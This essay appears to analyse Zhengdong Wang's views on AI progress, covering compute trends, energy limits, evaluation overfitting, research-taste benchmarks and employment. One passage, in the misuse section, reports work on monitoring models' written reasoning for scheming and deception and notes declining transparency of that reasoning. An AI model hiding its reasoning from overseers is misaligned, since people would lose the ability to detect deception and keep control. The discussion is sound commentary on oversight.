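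According to the theory, AI improves mainly because researchers get more computing power. Albanie traces the theory to a 1976 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. Moravec noted that intelligence had evolved more or less separately in octopuses and their relatives, birds, whales and primates, so it was unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of the human brain. He thought it depended on processing power. By his estimate, the human optic nerve performed about ten billion operations a second, over a million times more than Stanford's computers could. He compared his colleagues to the early engineers who built elaborate machines with flapping wings when they needed a stronger engine.

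In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching human thought would take about 100 million MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions a second), and that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s. Individual AI programs at the time had about 500 MIPS, so the gap was nearly 18 doublings, or about 26 years at one doubling every 18 months. He also attributed AI's long disappointment to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers got much cheaper, but budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, so a typical researcher had only about one MIPS for all 30 years.

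Moravec's date looks good in hindsight, since AI became broadly useful in the 2020s. But his estimate of the brain's computing power was a rough extrapolation, and a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right training.

The 2023 essay cites Moravec too, for the paradox that things children find easy are often the hardest for machines. In a passage that MBI Deep Dives quotes, Moravec pictures human skills as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social skills on the peaks, which he expected to stay dry for up to another half century. The compute theory therefore predicts the clumsy robots of 2026. This also makes the theory hard to test, because slow progress in robotics wouldn't count against it until the 2040s.

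Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* draws a similar conclusion from the history of AI methods. Researchers kept building human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, which helped for a while, until general methods based on search and learning overtook them by using more compute. Albanie spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision, and in early 2021 a simple system with far more training compute beat them.

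Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best as computing gets cheaper. Wang's argument also depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, which the lesson gives no reason to expect.

### Would a slowdown be strange?

Wang argues in his 2025 letter that a slowdown would be stranger than more progress, basing this on trends that have lasted through many changes of technology. In his passage on Herbert Simon, copied in *2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang*, he notes that firms have learning curves, in which the cost of each unit falls predictably as total production rises. The usual formula is c·x^(−b), where c is the cost of the first unit and x is the number produced so far. With b at 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about a fifth. Because the cost falls with total production rather than with time, it falls more slowly once firms stop increasing their yearly output.

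The 2023 essay opened with the same kind of argument, that optimists needed strong evidence because growth had long stayed below three per cent. This time the long record of rising compute means that sceptics need strong evidence. The two conclusions are compatible, because Moore's law ran for half a century while growth in the frontier economy stayed under three per cent. The compute trend alone therefore does not show that growth will accelerate.

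Wang's conviction came from experience as much as from graphs. He told Dahl that for five years he gave AI models problems he knew so well that he would notice if a model cheated, and that the results kept proving his predictions wrong. This is better evidence than an impressive demonstration, because he chose the problems himself and had expected the models to fail. If he kept underestimating the models, he was right to revise his forecasts upwards, but he couldn't tell from those errors how far to revise them. In the 2024 letter he asked, half seriously, why he shouldn't overcorrect and predict that in 2025 AI would reach every milestone people could measure. His examples included dexterous robots, which did not arrive that year.

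The same letter helps date his change of mind about AGI. He wrote in December 2024 that he had once been unsure he would see these milestones in his lifetime, but now thought most would come very soon. The unsigned summary of his *2025 Letter* puts his estimate for AGI at 8 to 15 years but includes no quotation to support this.

Wang told Dahl that he now expects AGI "in my lifetime", which is cautious by the standards of his field. Google's leaders were signalling in August that AGI was within reach, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg gives even odds of a "minimal AGI" by 2028 and rejects claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that it has already arrived, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

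### Chips, power and money

One of these trends has already weakened. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute grew at the same rate, halving the avoidable error in the Chinchilla formula would take about five years instead of two and a half. Better methods shorten both times, and Epoch's capability index was still above its trend in November. That supports Wang's claim that researchers find other ways to make progress, although slower chip growth may also take a few years to affect capabilities.

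Small changes in the growth rate greatly affect the more ambitious versions of the theory. *From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind report co-written by Legg, argues that rising compute could produce superintelligence even if no single model exceeded human ability, because so many copies could work together. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) relays the report's example, in which 1,000 copies multiply tenfold each year and reach 100 million in five years. At 2.5-fold a year, they would number about 98,000. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Five years at that rate would give about two million copies, but Epoch expects growth to slow. More efficient software could make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

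Electricity may be a tighter limit. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That is only about 15 per cent growth a year. Compute can grow much faster than this for a time, because new chips do more with each watt and AI takes a larger share of the power, but not forever. Qian's *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* introduces an argument that energy supply can grow only linearly while demand for compute grows exponentially. This overstates the limit on supply, since high prices encourage people to build power stations faster. Still, the largest AI data centre drew an estimated 946 megawatts in September, and one ten times its size would need the output of about nine large nuclear reactors.

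Some of the recent speed may also have come from using what already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the World Wide Web spread quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many with modems. If AI has had a similar head start, further growth has to wait for new factories, grid connections and investors. Wang is right that a halt would need an explanation, but a slowdown to half the recent pace would need much less of one and would still leave AI improving quickly.

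### Misuse, power and competition

Ramani and Wang ranked bias and misuse above existential threats in 2023 because they thought uncontrollable AI faced the same hurdles as an economic transformation. AI has since cleared several of the technical hurdles, so the essay's reasoning now implies that loss of control is closer than it seemed. Their ranking also didn't account for how long precautions take. If a danger is ten years away and the remedy takes ten years to develop, the work has to start now. The best defence of putting present harms first is that people can study them and test remedies, which is much harder with a system nobody has built.

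Misuse was still one of Wang's main concerns in 2026. He told Dahl that he worries more about malicious people using AI than about machines escaping control, and he considers the loss of individual liberty an even greater danger. He wants "a lot of competition" to prevent a serious concentration of power, and he says pluralism may be the value he prizes most.

There are good reasons to rank misuse above loss of control, as Wang does, since malicious people certainly exist and loss of control depends on disputed claims about what future systems will do. But confidence that people will stay in control depends on being able to see what models are doing. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that a model's written reasoning lets people watch for scheming and deception. According to 凤凰网, they also found a worrying decline in the transparency of that reasoning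 in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If transparency declines much further, people could lose control without noticing, and Wang's ranking would be hard to check.

Competition protects people from depending on a single company or government. The MBI Deep Dives writer hopes for similar reasons that neither the United States nor China wins the AI race decisively, since each may treat the rest of the world better while the outcome is uncertain. But Shah and Dragan warn that competitive pressure can weaken a company's incentive to keep its models transparent, and they see a role for regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They would need less government help if each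 company could safely slow down alone.

Competition can also make Wang's other worry worse. The more companies offer powerful models, the more likely a malicious user is to find one with poor safeguards. If the compute theory is right, competition will also be hard to maintain, because few organisations can afford the hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware that the best models will require. Wang advises people who resent big technology companies making the decisions to "just get involved", but most of them could do so only by joining one of those companies or asking a government to step in.

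## Why models pass the tests people can write, and what that leaves out

In his *2024 letter*, Wang argues that "the model does the eval". An eval, or evaluation, is a scored test for comparing models, and Wang thinks researchers nearly always manage to raise the scores. His account of Moore's law, in which engineers draw a line on a graph and work to stay on it, is one case of this broader argument. He thinks much of the argument about AI is over what the scores mean.

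### What to put on the y-axis

Wang explains the problem with a parable. A researcher has one model trained on Wikipedia and another on Reddit, and he needs to know which is better. He would like to use his company's share price, since some of his colleagues care about that most, but he would have to release each model and wait for the market to react. His boss suggests the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which is quick to mark and gives a number. The Wikipedia model gets a perfect score, so the researcher releases it. It flops because it is boring, whereas the public would have loved the Reddit model.

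The share price was closer to what the company wanted, but someone who compares models every day can't wait for it. They need a test that is fast and "legible", by which Wang means public and expressed in numbers. Such a test will leave out some of what they care about.

Wang's main real example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from medicine to moral philosophy. One question asks how many times a doctor should try to insert a cannula before passing the job to a senior colleague. Marking takes almost no effort. In one method that RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* describes, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. By the end of 2024, the leading models were getting 80 to 90 per cent of the questions right.

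Wang finds it hard to see how anyone who understood language could fail MMLU, so a low score can rule out understanding. But he doesn't think that passing proves understanding, since a high score shows only that the model can answer questions like these. He complains that researchers who use MMLU to make daily decisions treat it as nearly a definition of understanding, and that few of them defend this. Most other people have never read the questions and trust that the researchers chose well.

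He calls the resulting mistake overfitting to an evaluation. Past some point, a higher score no longer means more of the ability the test is meant to measure. The better-known kind of overfitting happens when a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new examples. Keeping test questions secret helps detect that kind, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

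In *Successful language model evals*, Wei calls evaluations "incentives for the research community" and thinks a team leader's key tasks include telling the team which one to optimise. Wang goes further and says that researchers do research only when they choose the evaluation, and are "just optimizing a number" the rest of the time.

### Why experts read the same scores differently

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the mathematician Terence Tao agree that AI can solve hard mathematics problems, and that an AI able to reason about anything would be very useful in research. In Wang's account, they disagree about how much solving those problems shows about general reasoning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the economist Matt Clancy agree that AI will soon act in the real world, and that progress would accelerate if economists could count AI as workers instead of equipment.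 They disagree about whether acting in the world is enough for AI to count as workers.

A teenager who wins a mathematics olympiad can usually reason well about other things too, so universities use the result as a guide to general ability. A machine may have the one skill without the others, so judging it by the same exam can mislead. Machines came to play chess well without the general intelligence that researchers once thought they would need. In 2024, some models that solved hard mathematics problems answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

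Wang imagines two commentators arguing about such failures. One decides the mathematics test was narrower than he had thought. The other replies that researchers can add the 9.11 question to the test, and the next model will get it right too. The scores are compatible with both views.

People also change their reading of a test when the result changes. AI's keenest supporters disliked François Chollet's puzzle test, ARC-AGI, while models did badly on it. They embraced it in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 passed the human level, and Chollet had to remind them that he had never said passing would imply AGI. People still disagree about whether newer, stronger models are AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AGI is here, according to Latent Space, while the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

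### Two conclusions and where they come from

Wang draws an optimistic conclusion from this, that "we will achieve every evaluation we can state", and a sceptical one, that "we will fall short on every capability we struggle to state".

Wang bases his optimistic conclusion on a list from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A problem suits AI if it has a vast number of combinations to search, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Go and protein structure had all of these. Wang thinks people can supply them for many more problems, though the clear objective is the hardest. Once a laboratory has one, he expects any sensible method to work. Amodei's account of how Claude learned to use a computer supports this view. Claude could already analyse images, so Anthropic gave it screenshots and trained it to say where to click, which took "not all that much additional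 training".

The sceptical conclusion goes back to what Ramani and Wang wrote in The Gradient about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that "we can know more than we can tell", and Dan Wang, who pointed out that an excellent kitchen and a detailed recipe won't produce a great dish if the cook has never cooked. Ramani and Wang kept meeting questions in their own jobs that some expert could answer but had never written the answer to. They also took from the economist Friedrich Hayek the idea that no single mind holds the knowledge an economy needs, and that some of it doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows the price of a new product before buyers and sellers have dealt with each other.

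Unrecorded knowledge is the easiest of these for AI companies to get, because they can pay experts to write it down. Know-how that nobody can put into words is less of an obstacle than it seems, because people writing a test only have to define success, not explain how to achieve it. For example, nobody can write out rules for recognising a friend's face, but programs have learned to do it from photographs that people labelled. Knowledge that doesn't exist yet is much harder to get, since there is nothing to copy and nothing to mark an answer against. Wang relies on this when he says that nobody can tell whether a novel is a classic until readers have engaged with it and time has passed.

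One of Wang's examples is weaker. He says researchers know how to carry out a scaling study but struggle to state the process that led Kaplan and colleagues to apply scaling laws to AI in the first place. The method is hard to state, but anyone with enough computers can check the result, a formula that predicts how well larger models will do. By Wang's own optimistic conclusion, a machine that searched for such formulas should be able to find one.

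### The 2024 predictions two years on

Wang's half-serious suggestion that AI might reach every measurable breakthrough in 2025 failed on robots alone. He seriously predicted that AI would almost surely achieve them all "very soon", and the evidence from mathematics supports him. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's test.

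Results on open problems are better evidence than either score. OpenAI says Astra has already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two in theoretical physics. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because nobody had them, and researchers wanted these results for their own sake, so the usual complaint that a test is only a stand-in for useful work doesn't apply. But open problems in mathematics are also ideal evaluations, because people stated them precisely long ago and a program can check a formal proof. Solving them is much weaker evidence that AI can pose a problem worth decades of work.

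Models have improved more slowly at everyday computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to one of the tests that Wang discussed in 2024.

Wang also predicted that models would soon saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a kernel (a small program that runs on a chip) faster. This has probably happened, judging by results on similar work. A talk at AI Engineer (2026) described an automated research system from Recursive that cut the record time for training a small language model from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, after people had made 83 record-setting contributions. On 235 kernel-writing tasks, the system closed 18 per cent of the remaining gap to the estimated optimum.

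Two years is too short to test his prediction that AI will fall short on writing classics. He has also changed what would count as a classic. He told Dahl that readers and writers can decide together that the human version matters, even if a machine writes something readers enjoy more. AI could then write superb novels and still produce no classics, because readers would care that a human wrote the book.

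Wang's prediction about law also extends decades into the future. Amodei hopes AI will make courts more impartial by applying fuzzy standards in a repeatable way, and Wang predicts that Amodei won't live to see it. Wang thinks people have plenty of definitions of justice and don't trust each other's. Companies now test models on legal work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes it among 11 fields. A perfect score on that benchmark wouldn't refute Wang, because the losing side in a lawsuit could still refuse to accept a machine's idea of fairness.

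So most of his predictions that can already be checked follow from his optimism. His record so far is good evidence for that half of the theory, but little evidence for or against the other half.

### Automated AI research

In 2023, the most common reply to Ramani and Wang was that AI would soon automate AI research, improve explosively and then solve everything else. In The Gradient, they called this "a narrow path to tread" because many of the same hurdles also apply to automating research. By the end of 2024, Wang expected confusion about whether models were automating research or only speeding up a researcher's rote tasks, as a calculator does. In 2026, he described AI that improves AI as "just some kind of meta-search". Dahl summarized this as putting off the real question of what makes a good evaluation. Recursive's results fit Wang's description, since people had set every measure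 that its system improved.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of what Wang thought was hard to state. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Each model is given a fixed problem, so the test measures only design and interpretation. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI writes the code, runs it and reports back, so that coding skill doesn't decide the outcome. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks as the standard.

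Taste is measured as the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, it would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The ratio for leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

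The quality of the final results has improved at a steady rate throughout, doubling about every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true because research often brings smaller gains as it goes on. Suppose the second half of an expert's 40 hours raises the score by only five per cent. A model that is five per cent better at every point then matches the expert's final score after 20 hours, giving a ratio of two. The saving in compute is real, but the three-month figure makes progress in the results look faster than it is.

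TasteVal is still evidence against Wang's scepticism, because Jaffe and Sherburn turned part of scientific judgement into a test and a model beat the experts on it. But they picked tasks with quick feedback, and they, not the model, chose the problem.

Tests of that choice have gone less well for AI. Anthropic built one, also called TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that human researchers agree with the test's labels 77 per cent of the time, and models do worse. According to a reply to a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, the human judges agreed better than chance only after discussing their scores. The models had no such discussion, which makes the comparison harder on them. The reply also supports Wang's Hayekian point, because the standard came partly out of the judges' conversation. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), another benchmark of research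 and engineering judgement, reports a cruder weakness in many models, whose answers change when the order of two options is swapped.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives research taste a much larger role than Wang does. Its model puts the chance of a "taste-only singularity", a runaway acceleration driven by better research taste alone, at 51 per cent. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the model, that chance rose to 88 per cent and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Their result assumes that their eight tasks represent frontier research and that the three-month doubling continues.

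Wang's question about good evaluations is a weak reason to expect slow progress in AI research. If choosing and checking evaluations takes a tenth of researchers' time and machines do the rest instantly, research still goes ten times faster. His question matters more for the direction of research, since a fast search can optimise the wrong test, as the man in the parable did. It is also a better objection to forecasts of superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to excel even at tasks nobody can yet score.

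Wang's views on invention have moved closer to the forecasters'. He told Dahl that Move 37, a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, looks like genius only to someone who hasn't searched the millions of alternatives. Dahl's notes extend the idea to knowledge work and eventually to invention. If that is right, a breakthrough like Kaplan's may need only a large enough search and a way to recognise the answer.

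### Can the sceptical conclusion be wrong?

Wang's conclusions are hard to refute when taken together. If AI masters something, he can say that people must have been able to state it, and if AI fails, he can say that they could not. Any failure that someone can measure becomes a new evaluation, which AI will pass according to his optimistic conclusion.

According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a senior researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over his tasks to AI in February, and it failed all of them. Epoch then wrote a detailed rubric for work such as graphic design and planning research, and by October the best models averaged 65 per cent on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.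 That is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks miss something, but Epoch measured the shortfall, so laboratories can now work on closing it.

The sceptical conclusion can be tested only if someone names the hard-to-describe abilities in advance and says what success would look like. Wang has named some, including making research breakthroughs, writing classic novels and giving trusted legal judgement. If scientists came to prefer AI's choice of research problems to their best colleagues' choices, and the results justified that preference, it would be strong evidence against him, provided no one had first written a test for choosing problems.

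Companies already train models on judgements that nobody can turn into rules. People look at two answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. It commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores that the second model gives to the two answers. If the scores differ by one point, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. The laboratory then trains the main model to write answers that score highly, without anyone having to define greatness first. Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful" and told Axios (*AI's taste test*, 2026) that the model's work comes closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great.

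This shows that Wang's conclusion is too broad as he words it, since people often recognise what they can't state. But the method learns from quick verdicts and averages them, so a novel that half the judges love and half hate can get the same score as one that everybody finds acceptable. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, asking for the judgement of a particular era or circle, but that can't reveal what the next era will admire. This leaves a narrower version of Wang's claim, that AI will struggle where people can't recognise success soon or disagree about whether they have seen it.

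Good evaluations may also become scarce because it is getting harder to find people expert enough to write them. ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* reports that laboratories first had undergraduates write test questions, then PhDs, then leading specialists, and that models now catch the specialists' mistakes. Proof checkers solve this problem for mathematics, but few other fields have anything like them.

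### Tasks and jobs

Wang applies the same reasoning to employment. He told Dahl that people have struggled to assess job performance since the pyramids, when an overseer could at least ask "How many rocks did you place?" Each time a tool takes over the part of a job that people can specify, the job shifts to what is left, such as judgement, purpose and even how much joy a person brings to colleagues. So automating the tasks doesn't automate the job. In The Gradient, Ramani and Wang gave the early example of investment services, where employment had risen even though the industry had gone digital and automated many tasks.

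More automation can also create work checking the results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which Clark quotes, describes this checking as the final bottleneck and predicts that automation will get exponentially cheaper while human limits keep checking expensive.

This doesn't guarantee that as many people will have jobs. A firm that needs people only for judgement may need far fewer of them, and employment in investment services could grow only because clients wanted more of what the industry sold. The part of a job that is hard to specify can also shrink, as TasteVal showed for the design of experiments. Wang's claim is a good reason to doubt that a list of automated tasks is a list of lost jobs, but it doesn't predict how many people the re-formed jobs will employ or what they will pay.
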